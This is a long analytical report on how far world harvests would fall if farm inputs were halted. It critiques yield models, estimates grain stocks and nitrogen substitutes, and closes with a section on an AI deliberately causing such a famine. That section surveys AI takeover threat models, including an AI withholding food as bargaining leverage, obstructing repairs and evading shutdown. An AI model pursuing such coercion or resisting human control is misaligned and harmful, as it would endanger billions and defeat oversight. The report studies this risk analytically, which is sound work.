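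Replacing gains with zero also inflates the average loss. Suppose two equal areas of wheat yield 7 and 2 tonnes per hectare, but the model estimates 5 and 4 tonnes, which gives the correct average. It predicts that losing inputs would cut both estimates by 40%, to 3 and 2.4 tonnes. Moersdorf and colleagues compare these predictions with the actual yields, so the better land appears to lose 57% and the poorer land to gain 20%. Setting that gain to zero raises the total loss from 40% to 44%. In the 2021 version, this step raised the phase 1 loss for maize from 20 to 29% and the phase 2 loss from 40 to 45%.

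The maps are therefore more useful for showing broad patterns than for assessing particular places. In the model's online repository, ALLFED's *LosingIndustryCropYields*, the developers advise against using the results for regional analysis or detailed emergency planning.

### Can differences between places predict what happens over time?

Farms that use a lot of fertilizer also tend to have better seed, roads, training and credit. The model accounts for soil and climate but not for these advantages, so it may attribute some of their benefits to fertilizer or tractors. That would make the predicted losses too large.

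Errors in the maps have the opposite effect, because they obscure the link between inputs and yields. The pesticide map, for example, extrapolates American application rates to the rest of the world. This may be one reason the model implies that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides.

The model also predicts yield losses too early on rich soils, because it leaves out nitrogen remaining in the soil from earlier fertilizer. Heavily fertilized wheat near Beijing, for example, lost only 13% of its yield in its first season without nitrogen. Most of the low-input farms in the data have used little fertilizer for decades, so their yields roughly show what a field would eventually produce without fertilizer, not what it would produce in the first year or two. On poor soils with little nitrogen in reserve, the timing may be about right.

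The equation also omits interactions between inputs, so losing one always lowers yield by the same percentage, whatever else the farmer has. Losing both water and nitrogen actually lowers yield by less than compounding the two separate losses would suggest, because a crop short of water gains little from nitrogen. Losing both herbicide and tractors lowers it by more, because plowing can partly replace spraying. Omitting these interactions could therefore make the result too high or too low.

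Moersdorf and colleagues had no global data on crop varieties or seed supplies, so they expect that they underestimated the losses. They are probably right about maize, because hybrid maize yields less when farmers replant its seed, but the omission should matter less for wheat.

The model also leaves out land that farmers could no longer plant or harvest, which matters more. If wheat yields fell by 48% and farmers could work only 80% of their land, the remaining production would be:

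0.52 × 0.80 ≈ 0.42

Production would then fall by 58%. People might also clear new land, but doing so on a large scale would be hard without machinery.

The scenario also assumes that transport still works well enough to deliver rationed fertilizer and fuel, and that farmers have trained cattle and suitable tools by the second year. Neither is certain after a global blackout, and losses would be larger if either assumption failed. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the true losses would probably be higher than their estimates.

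### Checking the model against real fields

The model predicts a 48% loss of wheat yield when farmers lose pesticides, tractors and pumped water as well as nitrogen fertilizer. Wheat at Broadbalk loses 81% from lack of nitrogen alone. Much of the difference arises because Broadbalk starts from a higher yield. Well-fertilized wheat there yields 9.1 tonnes per hectare, while the world average in Mörsdorf's data is 3.1. The reduced yields are similar. The model predicts 2.0 tonnes in phase 1 and 1.6 in phase 2, and Broadbalk's unfertilized plots yield 1.7. In the most intensively farmed parts of Central Europe, where yields are closer to Broadbalk's, the model predicts losses of up to 75%.

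The similar end points still suggest that the model is optimistic, because Broadbalk's wheat lacks only nitrogen. An average field that lost every input should end up lower, unless its soil supplied more nitrogen than Broadbalk's. Many soils do supply more, but others are dry or thin.

Part of the problem is the shape of the model's nitrogen response. In experiments the response flattens as the dose rises, but in the model every extra kilogram raises the yield by the same percentage, so each adds more grain than the one before. This is a serious flaw when modeling a complete halt, because the model treats the first kilograms of the dose as the least important, when they are the most valuable and the last to be lost as supply falls to zero.

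For example, a wheat field that normally receives 190 kg of nitrogen would get 23 kg in phase 1. On the long-term Broadbalk curve, that amount raises the yield by about two-thirds compared with no fertilizer, but with the 2021 coefficient the increase is only 7%. A small stock of fertilizer could therefore raise yields much more than the model predicts.

The difference is also large for the average wheat cell, where nitrogen falls from 88 to 8 kg. The 2021 model predicts a loss of 21% from this change alone, while the Broadbalk curve gives 45 to 62% if rain, soil and microbes supply another 30 to 60 kg. Combining the Broadbalk losses with the model's effects for pesticides and tractors gives a total loss of about 65 to 76%. That is probably too high for the world as a whole, because much wheat grows on dry land where lack of water limits the response to nitrogen. But the long-run loss for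 wheat could easily be well above 48%.

Sri Lanka's ban provides a partial test for rice. In the 2021 version, removing all fertilizer and pesticides from an average rice cell lowers the yield by roughly 17%. The loss during the ban was 34%, or about 25% after accounting for weather. This was larger than predicted even though it came in the first season, when soils still held some nitrogen, but one country's harvest is not enough to reject a global model.

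North Korea's harvest fell by about a third between 1990 and 1994, which is close to the average fall in the model for Asia, although North Korean farmers still had some inputs. The comparison is loose because the country's farming was unusually dependent on those inputs.

### Other estimates of yield

The first global estimate, made in 2016 by D. D. Cole, David Denkenberger and three colleagues, was simpler and more pessimistic. They assumed that without industry, yields would return to preindustrial levels, which they put at 60% below today's. Mörsdorf reports that they considered this figure conservative, and describes the later model's results as optimistic.

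The 60% figure has the advantage of coming from farming that worked without industrial inputs, but modern farmers would start from different conditions. Most lack the animals and tools of preindustrial farmers, but they know far more about plant disease and nutrition and could keep some better crop varieties. The gap between preindustrial and modern yields is also uncertain. Mörsdorf cites data showing that staple yields have at least quadrupled since before the Industrial Revolution, so a return to preindustrial yields would be a loss of at least 75%.

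Denkenberger helped write both estimates, and the later model uses the earlier work's figure for stored diesel, so the two are not independent.

A separate model supports the regional pattern. *Data for article Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more* (Ahvo, 2023) contains maps of yields after cuts of 25, 50 and 75% in fertilizer, machinery and pesticides, separately and together, and estimates for farms with none of these inputs. The shocks reduce yields more in the world's high-yielding areas, as the article's full title states. Because the model includes partial cuts, it suits trade disruptions better than the all-or-nothing machinery variable of Moersdorf and colleagues, but its scenarios do not include a loss of irrigation.

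Newer crop models mostly address climate change. *Predicting Agricultural Productivity Under Climate Change Using Crop Yield Emulator* (Braide, Thomas and Robertson, 2026) presents a fast statistical substitute for a detailed crop simulation that estimates how seven crops respond to nitrogen, rainfall, temperature and carbon dioxide. Such a model could help correct the nitrogen response, but it would still need to account for tractors, pesticides and unharvested land.

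### What would happen to the food trade?

Countries that import much of their food are also affected by yield losses in the countries they buy from. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect on trade by applying the phase 2 losses to the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybean. It reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, so if yields in an exporting country fall by 30%, every country that buys from it receives 30% less from it.

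Most countries lost 20 to 30% of their wheat and rice imports and 20 to 40% of their soybean imports. Some countries in Africa and Europe lost 40 to 60% of their imported wheat. China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt were among those that lost the most wheat by weight. An African country could therefore lose a good deal of its food even if its own fields did fairly well.

Few countries changed their main trading partners, because all the big exporters lost a fairly similar share of their crops. Russia did somewhat better than its rivals because its wheat farmers use less fertilizer, and it slightly overtook the United States and Canada as an exporter.

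Jehn and colleagues compared this with a simulated nuclear war between India and Pakistan in which smoke from burning cities cooled the planet. The median loss of wheat yield was similar, but after the war most countries lost 50 to 100% of their food imports. The cold did the most damage in northern exporting countries such as Canada, Russia and the United States, while the damage from losing inputs was more even across countries.

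Jehn and colleagues probably underestimate import losses because they gave every grid cell in a country equal weight, however much grain it produced. Exports tend to come from the most productive land, which also loses the most without inputs. They weighted the cells equally partly to match the nuclear war data.

A bigger problem is the assumption that exporters would cut exports and domestic use by the same percentage. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, uses 60 and exports 40. If its harvest falls to 52 tonnes, the method assumes it would export 21 tonnes and keep 31, about half of what it normally uses. A government facing hunger at home would be more likely to keep all 52 tonnes and export nothing. Jehn and colleagues expect many countries to ban exports and describe their results as the minimum change. Feeding less grain to animals could free some for export, but only if governments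 chose to sell it.

The calculation is also based on normal transport, although ships, ports and trains need fuel and electricity. Moersdorf and colleagues assume instead that global trade would largely stop for lack of transport. If they are right, countries that now import most of their grain would lose nearly all of those imports, even if farmers abroad had grain to spare.

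## How far could food stocks and substitute inputs fill the gap?

After a worldwide loss of inputs, the harvest could provide about 2,300 kilocalories per person a day if people ate almost everything farmers grew. It would provide only about 1,600 if livestock and biofuel producers kept their present share. Stored grain would feed the world outside China for less than three months. Legumes, manure and human waste could replace part of the missing nitrogen, but much of this replacement would arrive a season or more too late for the first poor harvests.

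### Calories in a smaller harvest

FAO's forecast of 3,000 million tonnes of cereals for 2026 comes to about 360 kg for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. A kilogram of grain contains roughly 3,450 kcal, so if people ate all of it they would each get:

360 × 3,450 ÷ 365 ≈ 3,400 kcal a day

Moersdorf and colleagues predict a 48% loss of wheat and maize once stored inputs run out. A loss of that size would leave about 1,750 kcal. The loss is smaller for rice in their model, which would add roughly 100 kcal.

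Other crops help a good deal. Soybeans contain about 650 kcal per person a day, most of which now goes to animals. Roots, sugar, pulses, fruit, vegetables and the other oil crops contain very roughly 1,200 more. The model does not cover these crops, so the table uses an assumed 50% fall in their output. The last column is also based on the assumption that farmers can't plant or harvest a fifth of their land.

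| Energy per person (kcal a day) | Now | Lower yields | Lower yields, a fifth of land unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 3,400 | 1,750 | 1,400 |
| Soybeans | 650 | 380 | 300 |
| Other crops | 1,200 | 600 | 480 |
| Total | 5,250 | 2,730 | 2,180 |
| After seed and 13% waste | – | about 2,300 | about 1,800 |

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, sets an emergency ration at an average of 2,100 kcal a day and assumes that Americans could cut food waste from 33% to 13%. By that standard, the first harvest in the table is just enough and the second is too small. Fish and grass-fed animals would add perhaps 100 to 200 kcal. But if every crop lost 65%, which is possible for wheat in the long run, only about 1,500 kcal would remain.

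These figures also assume that no crops go to animal feed or fuel. If livestock and American ethanol plants kept taking their usual 42% of the world's cereals, and livestock kept eating soybean meal, the 2,300 kcal would fall to about 1,600, even counting the meat, eggs and milk they produce.

### How long would stored grain last?

FAO expects carry-over stocks of cereals to reach a record of almost 980 million tonnes by the end of the 2026/27 season, according to the Russian news report *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). At the present rate of use, the grain would last four months. If people ate all of it and wasted none, it would last a little over six months.

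China holds more than half of the world's stocks of the main grains. The table uses forecasts from *WASDE* (2026), the June edition of the US Department of Agriculture's monthly crop report. The last column shows how long each stock would last if it were divided equally among the population and each person ate 2,100 kcal of grain a day and nothing else.

| Carry-over stocks (million tonnes) | Wheat | Maize | Rice | Months of food |
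|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 120.9 | 166.1 | 108.0 | 15 |
| United States | 20.3 | 49.8 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Russia | 12.1 | 0.9 | – | 5 |
| Brazil | 2.1 | 11.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| India | 30.0 | – | 50.0 | 3 |
| European Union | 14.6 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| World | 275.4 | 281.2 | 192.8 | 5 |
| World outside China | 154.6 | 115.1 | 84.8 | just under 3 |

USDA's world total is about 200 million tonnes smaller than FAO's, probably in large part because China does not publish its stocks and the two agencies estimate them differently. World totals had hardly changed by October, when USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) also put soybean stocks at 124 million tonnes. Brazil holds about 37 million tonnes of those soybeans, so its position is better than the table suggests. Nigeria has one of the thinnest reserves, with enough wheat and rice to feed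 its people for just over two weeks.

Carry-over stocks are what remains just before the next harvest, so most countries hold much more for most of the year. Richards calculates that American stores would feed the country for 21 to 22 months in September, when they are lowest, and for almost 70 months in December, after the maize and soybean harvests. His September figure is about twice the one in the table, partly because it includes soybeans and newly harvested wheat. A halt in early winter would therefore leave North America with several years of food, if people stopped feeding the crops to animals. Countries south of the equator harvest at other times.

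In theory, the 980 million tonnes of grain in stock could make up a shortfall of 300 kcal per person a day for about three years. The main difficulty would be moving it. A city of 10 million people needs about 6,000 tonnes of grain a day at emergency rations, or 176 large truckloads, and much of the stock is across an ocean from the countries with the least grain.

Grain is already piling up around the Black Sea, where people don't need it. World stocks are rising largely because war has disrupted exports from Russia and Ukraine, according to FAO (2026). Judging by the later figures in *USDA Cuts Black Sea Wheat Exports as Global Trade Slows* (Good, 2026), USDA raised its forecast of the two countries' wheat stocks by almost 13 million tonnes between June and November, enough to feed 57 million people for a year. Importers can still buy elsewhere in 2026 because other exporters have working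 ports, but they could not if shipping stopped everywhere.

### Grain that now goes to animals and fuel

Diverting animal feed to people would provide far more food than using up food stocks. According to FAO, animals ate 927 million tonnes of coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops) in 2025/26, and people ate 234 million. Animals also eat about 160 million tonnes of wheat a year. Together, this feed contains more than 1,200 kcal per day for every person in the world.

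The United States turned about 5,600 million bushels of maize into fuel ethanol in 2025/26, according to USDA figures republished by CME Group. That is 142 million tonnes, enough to feed 640 million people, although ethanol plants return about a third of the weight as animal feed. American biofuel makers also use 8 million tonnes of soybean oil, more than half of the country's total. This oil contains enough energy for another 93 million people, though they would need other foods as well.

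Slaughtering an animal frees its feed the same day. The world's livestock eat about 90 million tonnes of grain a month, so each month of delay uses up grain that could feed everyone for 18 days. Farmers should reduce chicken and pig numbers first, because these animals eat mostly grain and soybeans, while cattle and sheep can live on grass. Meat chickens are ready for slaughter at about six weeks, so farmers can empty their sheds in that time by not hatching new chicks. Pigs take about six months to grow, so farmers would have to kill many of them early.

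The meat would not last long. Americans own about 1.5 billion chickens, 74 million pigs and 92 million cattle, which could in theory feed the country for 165 days. Richards estimates that they would provide only 44 days of food, because people could process and store just 30% of the meat. Without power for refrigeration, people would have to salt, smoke or dry it, and might save less than that. Large chicken and pig sheds depend on electric fans, and in hot weather the animals can suffocate within hours of a power failure. Their deaths would free up their feed at once, but most of the meat would rot. Farmers would also need to keep enough cattle for plowing.

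Diverting animal feed to people would help rich countries most. In low-income countries that import much of their food, the average person already eats 72 kg of coarse grain a year, compared with 28 kg worldwide, so these countries have little feed to divert. People elsewhere would have to get used to eating feed maize. It is safe if it is dry and free of mold, but people who eat little else develop pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin (vitamin B3). Soaking the maize in lime water, as Mexican cooks do for tortillas, lets the body absorb its niacin.

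### Replacing the nitrogen

A small amount of nitrogen would greatly increase the yield of a field that otherwise received none. On the long-term curve for cereals, going from 30 to 60 kg of available nitrogen per hectare raises the yield from 25% to 46% of its maximum. That extra 30 kg is a fraction of what many farmers apply now. The table gives typical amounts, which vary widely with soil and weather.

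| Source | Usable nitrogen for the next crop (kg/ha) | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Clover grown for a full year | 60–120 | 1–2 years |
| Vetch or clover between two grain crops | 30–80 | 6–9 months |
| Peas, beans or soybeans | 0–40 | One season |
| 10 tonnes of cattle manure | 15–25 | Weeks |
| Urine and feces of 10 people for a year | 25–35 | 1–12 months of safe storage |
| Ammonia made with electricity | 100 or more | Years, unless the plant exists |

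Clover adds the most without industry, but it takes land away from grain. Suppose a farmer puts a quarter of the land under clover each year, and each of the three grain crops that follow gets 30 kg from it. The farm then produces:

0.75 × 0.46 ≈ 0.35

This is 35% of its maximum grain harvest, compared with 25% if it grows only grain without fertilizer. The farm eventually harvests almost 40% more, but in the first year it gives up a quarter of its grain land without any increase in yield, and hungry people might not wait for the later gain. Clover seed would also be scarce for several years. A hectare of clover yields perhaps 300 kg of seed, enough to sow about 25 hectares, but often only in its second summer.

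Soybeans are easier to expand, because people could eat them in the year they plant them. The average American crop yields about 3.6 tonnes per hectare, or 16 million kcal. Irrigated maize on Bayer's unfertilized Nebraska strip eventually settled at 4.4 tonnes per hectare, which contains about as many calories. Soybeans also have several times as much protein, so switching to them would probably be the best response to a lack of nitrogen on much of the American maize belt. Seed might not be a serious obstacle there. At 70 kg per hectare, the world's carry-over soybeans would be enough to sow more than all of the world's cropland, although many would no longer sprout and each variety only suits certain latitudes.

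Farms already have manure, but too little to fill the gap. A tonne of cattle manure contains only about 5 kg of nitrogen, and crops get perhaps half of that in the first season. Slaughtering pigs and poultry to save grain would reduce the manure supply, but saving the grain matters more because the animals eat much more food than they provide.

Human waste is the largest source of nitrogen that cities now throw away. Each person excretes about 4 kg of nitrogen a year, which adds up to some 33 million tonnes worldwide, or 45 kg for every hectare of cereals. People would excrete less on a poorer diet. Most of the nitrogen is in urine, which farmers can use after storing it for one to six months to kill germs, while feces need longer. Villages could start within weeks, but a city of 10 million people produces about 5 million tonnes of urine a year, and most of its toilets mix this with far more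 water. Without trucks, only farms at the city's edge would get much of it.

Small ammonia plants could run on electricity instead of natural gas, using an electrolyzer to split hydrogen from water and the Haber-Bosch process to combine it with nitrogen from the air. This takes about 11,000 kWh per tonne of ammonia, or around 1,300 kWh to supply one hectare with 100 kg of nitrogen. A plant the size of the original one at Oppau, which made 30 tonnes a day, would need about 14 megawatts of steady power and could fertilize 90,000 hectares a year at that rate. Replacing all of today's synthetic nitrogen would take nearly 12,000 such plants. Engineers have the designs, but they would need electrolyzers, compressors and catalysts from factories that may have stopped.

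### Evidence from organic farming

Organic farmers work without synthetic nitrogen, and trials typically find that their yields are about 20 to 25% lower than conventional yields. A global halt would likely cause a larger loss, because many organic fields get manure from animals fed on conventionally grown crops, and comparisons of single harvests leave out the years when the field grew clover instead of food.

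Muntwyler, Lugato and colleagues included both effects in *Modeling Organic Agriculture Expansion in the EU* (2026). They used DayCent, a computer model that simulates the daily movement of carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus through soil and crops, on a one-kilometer grid of the EU and the United Kingdom. On land converted to organic farming, they set mineral fertilizer to zero, kept manure at its present level and replaced some of the cereals with legumes and fodder. They also lowered the crops' potential growth to allow for weeds, insects and disease.

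In the model, converting a quarter of the land to organic farming reduced average grain and tuber yields by about 6.5% and mineral nitrogen use by about 15%. Converting all of it cut grain and tuber output by 55.7%, compared with the loss of about 42% that scaling up the first result would give. The difference arises partly because the model first converts land with surplus nutrients or serious erosion, then land that loses the least yield, so full conversion also includes the less suitable land.

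Moersdorf and colleagues predict a 44% loss for Europe after stored inputs run out, assuming that farmers have no tractors and little manure. Farmers in the European model have tractors and more manure, as well as planned rotations and about a decade to adapt, yet they lose 55.7%. Part of that loss comes from land moving from grain to fodder, so the two figures measure somewhat different things. The comparison is still another reason to think that 44% is too low. Muntwyler and colleagues found that planting vetch between main crops raised yields but also increased the nitrogen that escaped into water.

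### Food made without farming

Richards asks how a country could feed itself if every crop died at once and none would grow again. His best option for the United States is bacteria that eat methane. Factories already grow them in tanks of water supplied with natural gas and oxygen, then dry them into a high-protein powder, mostly for animal feed. Feeding all Americans this way would take about 16% of the country's gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion of new factories. Richards thinks the country could probably build the factories before its stored food ran out, but with little room for error if the disaster came in September. The powder is not a complete diet, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

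Other methods have tighter limits. Growing enough crops under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the United States generates. Converted paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants could make enough sugar from wood in a year to supply about three months of food. Mushrooms grown on wood are more nutritious than this sugar, but they need 15 to 25 times as much wood for the same calories.

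All the large-scale methods need working industry, and Richards assumes that infrastructure is undamaged. A loss of farm inputs is nearly the reverse of his disaster, because the plants are alive but the gas and electricity supplies have stopped. The bacteria also need ammonia for nitrogen, so they could not replace the missing fertilizer factories.

If some gas and power survived, using them to make fertilizer would feed many more people. By a rough calculation, the gas that Richards would use to feed some 340 million Americans could instead make about 180 million tonnes of ammonia. That is close to current world production and enough to help grow food for almost 4 billion people.

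## How would hunger unfold if an AI kept these inputs halted?

If an AI kept fertilizer, diesel, pumped water and pesticides from the world's farmers, harvests might fall by about a third in the first year and by more than half in the second. In principle, stored grain and crops now fed to animals could feed everyone for more than four years after the first poor harvest. Billions of people could still starve much sooner if the food did not reach them. Humans would not go extinct, because farmers without these inputs would still grow enough food for billions.

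### Who has argued that AI could kill on this scale?

Most people who think a misaligned AI could kill billions have had means other than cutting off farm supplies in mind. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could overpower humanity by their numbers. He estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He mentions biological weapons, military robots and disabled equipment, but not food or farm supplies.

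*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes one possible path to extinction, which centers on an engineered disease. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's wider claim is that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI. That claim does not depend on how the AI would kill.

In 2025, the think tank RAND examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change as possible causes of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's conclusion most closely related to food was that the world has too few nuclear warheads to contaminate all its farmland.

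Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people, on average across possible outcomes. He lists three causes: killing during the takeover, side effects of the AIs' industrial expansion, and AIs that want people dead. He does not discuss famine, which could play a part in any of these.

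Work from 2026 focuses more on infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes electricity, water, transport and logistics among the services whose failure could lead to a catastrophe, but it does not trace the effects to farms.

Starvation is the main cause of death in only one of these scenarios, from Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Robots take over the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Most of the remaining people die within a few years. However, the robots take the land, not the fertilizer and fuel. The case for a famine caused by halted inputs therefore rests on evidence from farming rather than on any detailed argument about AI.

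### From the standing crop to the third harvest

Crops already in the field would suffer first from a lack of water. Irrigated maize can run short of water within ten days in midsummer, while a rain-fed crop that already has its nitrogen would ripen almost normally. Farmers would then need diesel for the harvest. If trucks stopped, cities could run out of food within days, even with plenty of grain in the countryside.

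For the first harvest planted after the halt, farmers would still have some stored fertilizer, pesticide and diesel, as well as the nitrogen left in their soil. Moersdorf and colleagues' model gives a 31% loss for this harvest. By the second harvest, the stored inputs would be gone. Many farmers would sow grain saved from hybrid maize, which yields about a third less, and weeds would have had a year to spread. If farmers also couldn't work a fifth of their land, output would be about 58% below normal.

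The third harvest is harder to predict. Soil nitrogen would keep falling on many fields, but farmers would have had two years to train oxen, switch to soybeans and spread human waste on their land. The table uses a 65% loss, on the assumption that these measures would help only modestly. It shows how much food each harvest would provide for 8.3 billion people, after subtracting what is kept for seed or wasted.

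| Harvest | Fall in output | People eat nearly all the crops (kcal per person a day) | Animals and fuel plants keep their present share (kcal per person a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last normal harvest | – | 4,400 | 3,100 |
| First after the halt | 31% | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Second | 58% | 1,800 | 1,300 |
| Third | 65% | 1,500 | 1,100 |

An emergency ration is about 2,100 kcal a day. If people stopped feeding crops to animals at the first poor harvest, they would have 900 kcal per person a day to spare that year. The world's carry-over stocks of grain would add about 950 kcal a day for one year. The second harvest would fall 300 kcal short of the ration and later ones 600 kcal short, so after the second harvest was eaten, the reserve would last another:

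(900 + 950 − 300) ÷ 600 ≈ 2.6 years

Everyone could therefore have an emergency ration for about four and a half years from the first poor harvest. Waiting a year to cut back livestock would shorten this by a year and a half. The calculation assumes that no grain spoils in storage and that people can move it anywhere in the world, so four and a half years is an upper limit.

### A short halt and a lasting one

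The damage from a two-month halt would depend greatly on when it began. The table assumes that all the inputs stop together and describes the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the world's grain grows.

| Halt begins | If supplies return after two months | If the halt lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | Most grain is already in store, but India's winter wheat misses some irrigation | People have many months before the first poor harvest |
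| Early March | Wheat and dry-season rice in Asia lose pumped water as the grain forms, and some European wheat misses its spring nitrogen | Much of the stored grain is gone, and the next wheat harvest is already poor |
| Early July | Irrigated maize runs dry at flowering, and farmers need stored diesel to harvest wheat | Old stocks are near their lowest, and part of the crop in the field is at risk |

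In a short halt, the loss of nitrogen matters least. A two-month stoppage, plus five to eight weeks to restart the ammonia plants, would eliminate almost 30% of a year's ammonia production. An English wheat farmer who had to use 30% less nitrogen would lose about 3% of the first season's yield, according to the long-term curve adjusted for nitrogen left in the soil. Losing pumped water could be far worse for a farmer whose maize was about to flower. But a full year without pumps would cut the world's cereal harvest by only about 10%, so two months should cut it by less, as long as farmers had fuel to harvest the rest.

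Stocks could cover a loss of that size. Poor families might still go hungry as prices rose, but the next crop could be close to normal. A lasting halt is more dangerous because each poor harvest leaves less grain in store for the next year. The starting date would matter less over time. By the third year, fields would be in much the same condition in a country that lost these inputs in July as in one that lost them in November, though the first country would probably have run out of grain sooner.

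### What would have to go wrong for billions to starve?

Once the reserves were gone, a harvest worth 1,500 kcal per person per day could provide emergency rations of 2,100 kcal for about 5.9 billion people, leaving 2.4 billion with nothing. If livestock and biofuel plants kept their share of the harvest, about 4 billion would have nothing. These are not forecasts of deaths, because people can survive for a long time on somewhat less than 2,100 kcal, as Cubans apparently did in the early 1990s.

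The halt would therefore probably kill billions only if it covered most countries and lasted for several harvests, while repairs failed and food did not reach the hungry.

No halt has covered most of the world. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways a failure could spread that far. Many services might share a weakness, or the failure of one might bring down others. The second happened within North Korea, where shortages of coal, power and rail transport made one another worse. But the world's ammonia plants use different fuels and operate under different governments, and in 2026 China's coal-based plants helped make up for urea stuck in the Persian Gulf.

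Even one large surviving producer would make a great difference. China makes 31% of the world's ammonia. If only its plants kept running and farmers everywhere shared the fertilizer evenly, an English wheat field would get 59 kg of nitrogen per hectare instead of 190 kg. Its long-term yield would be 57% of normal, compared with 22% without fertilizer. China would probably keep most of the fertilizer, which would make its 1.4 billion people much safer.

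An AI would differ most from a war or a solar storm in how long the halt could last, because it might keep stopping people from rebuilding. To do so, it would have to hold power on several continents for years against billions of people with strong reasons to resist. A single lapse in its control could help a great deal, because crops respond to nitrogen at once, as Sri Lanka's rice did when fertilizer came back.

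People could restore these inputs fairly quickly if the equipment were intact and the AI did not interfere, but badly damaged ammonia plants could take years to fix or replace. Hunger would also drive skilled operators away from the plants to look for food. In the meantime, people would improvise with wood gas, oxen, hand hoes and compost. These would save many lives, but they work best on small farms with shallow groundwater and plenty of workers. They would do much less for the large grain farms that supply most exports, or for land that depends on deep wells.

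A failure of distribution is the most likely of these conditions, because it has happened many times without an AI. North Korea could not move all the rice it harvested, and governments tend to keep scarce supplies at home, as China and Russia did with fertilizer in 2021. Moving China's large grain stocks to Africa would require fuel, working ports and China's consent. Sri Lanka was able to buy rice from India, but after a worldwide halt there might be no country with rice to sell. On the other hand, governments have often rationed food successfully, and hungry people can travel to where the grain is if it cannot be shipped.

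These conditions would tend to occur together. An AI able to stop supplies on every continent could probably also obstruct repairs, and a lack of fuel would stop both tractors and food deliveries. Multiplying separate probabilities for each condition would therefore understate the danger.

### Would an AI starve the people it depends on?

An AI that wrecked industry might also destroy itself, because data centers need electricity, replacement parts and people to maintain them. The research group AI Impacts makes this argument about an AI that kills everyone at once. Its processors would last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, so the AI's survival would depend on skills it had never tested. It could practice first, but an AI learning to run chip factories would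 be easier to notice than a hidden goal. One reader objected that this overstates the difficulty, because it ignores obvious partial solutions that an AI would look for.

It is unclear how soon AI and robots could maintain and expand their own power plants, mines and factories without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, says this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. He points out that delivery robots and driverless cars have spread much more slowly than their early success suggested. They also disagree about how many people AI would need at an intermediate stage, when it makes the decisions and people do the remaining physical work. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions.

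An AI's need for human workers would be a better argument against extinction than against famine. The AI would have a reason to feed those workers, but not necessarily anyone else. Feeding 50 million workers would take about 11 million tonnes of grain a year, less than half a percent of the present harvest. However, the AI could not safely neglect everyone else, because the workers' spare parts and tools come from a much larger economy, and the workers might refuse to work if their relatives were starving.

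An AI might also use food as a threat. A misaligned AI could seek bargaining leverage by gaining control of critical systems, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). To bargain with food, it would have to be able to restore supplies, and governments might give in long before the stored grain ran out. Greenblatt says that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies, at least for a while. He expects weaker AIs to kill more people during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise.

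### Would people have time to respond?

People would notice stopped pumps and fertilizer plants within hours or days, many months before the worst harvests. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* presents such a delay as a serious problem for an AI, because people who do not die at once have time to retaliate. They could also cut off its electricity, which an AI, unlike people, needs constantly. Governments could use the same months to ration diesel, slaughter livestock and save seed.

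Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough to stop it. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also thinks a large population of AIs could find computers that people could not shut down. If he is right, several months would help people survive the famine but might not help them end the halt.

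The AI might also gain control before anyone went hungry. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, similarly argues that conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control this way could then kill people by any means, over any length of time.

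Halting farm inputs therefore seems a poor way for an AI to gain power, because it is slow and obvious and would turn everyone against the AI. Famine is more plausible after people have lost control, when it might be a side effect of the AI putting the gas, electricity and land to other uses.

### Famine and extinction

Farmers who use few inputs would lose less of their harvest, but this does not always protect their countries from hunger. Yields would probably fall less in Africa than in North America, but the United States grows so much maize and soybean for animals and fuel that it could lose half its harvest and still feed its people. Many African countries import grain and have little animal feed to divert to people. An Ethiopian family with oxen and its own field might eat almost as well as before, while people in a city that depends on imported wheat could be among the first to starve.

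Those low-input farms are a major reason a famine would not cause human extinction. Even at the yields of 1900, modern farmland could feed about 3 billion people. As people died, fewer would also have to share the remaining food. Hunger alone would kill everyone only if harvests failed almost completely everywhere, including on farms that have never used tractors or synthetic fertilizer.

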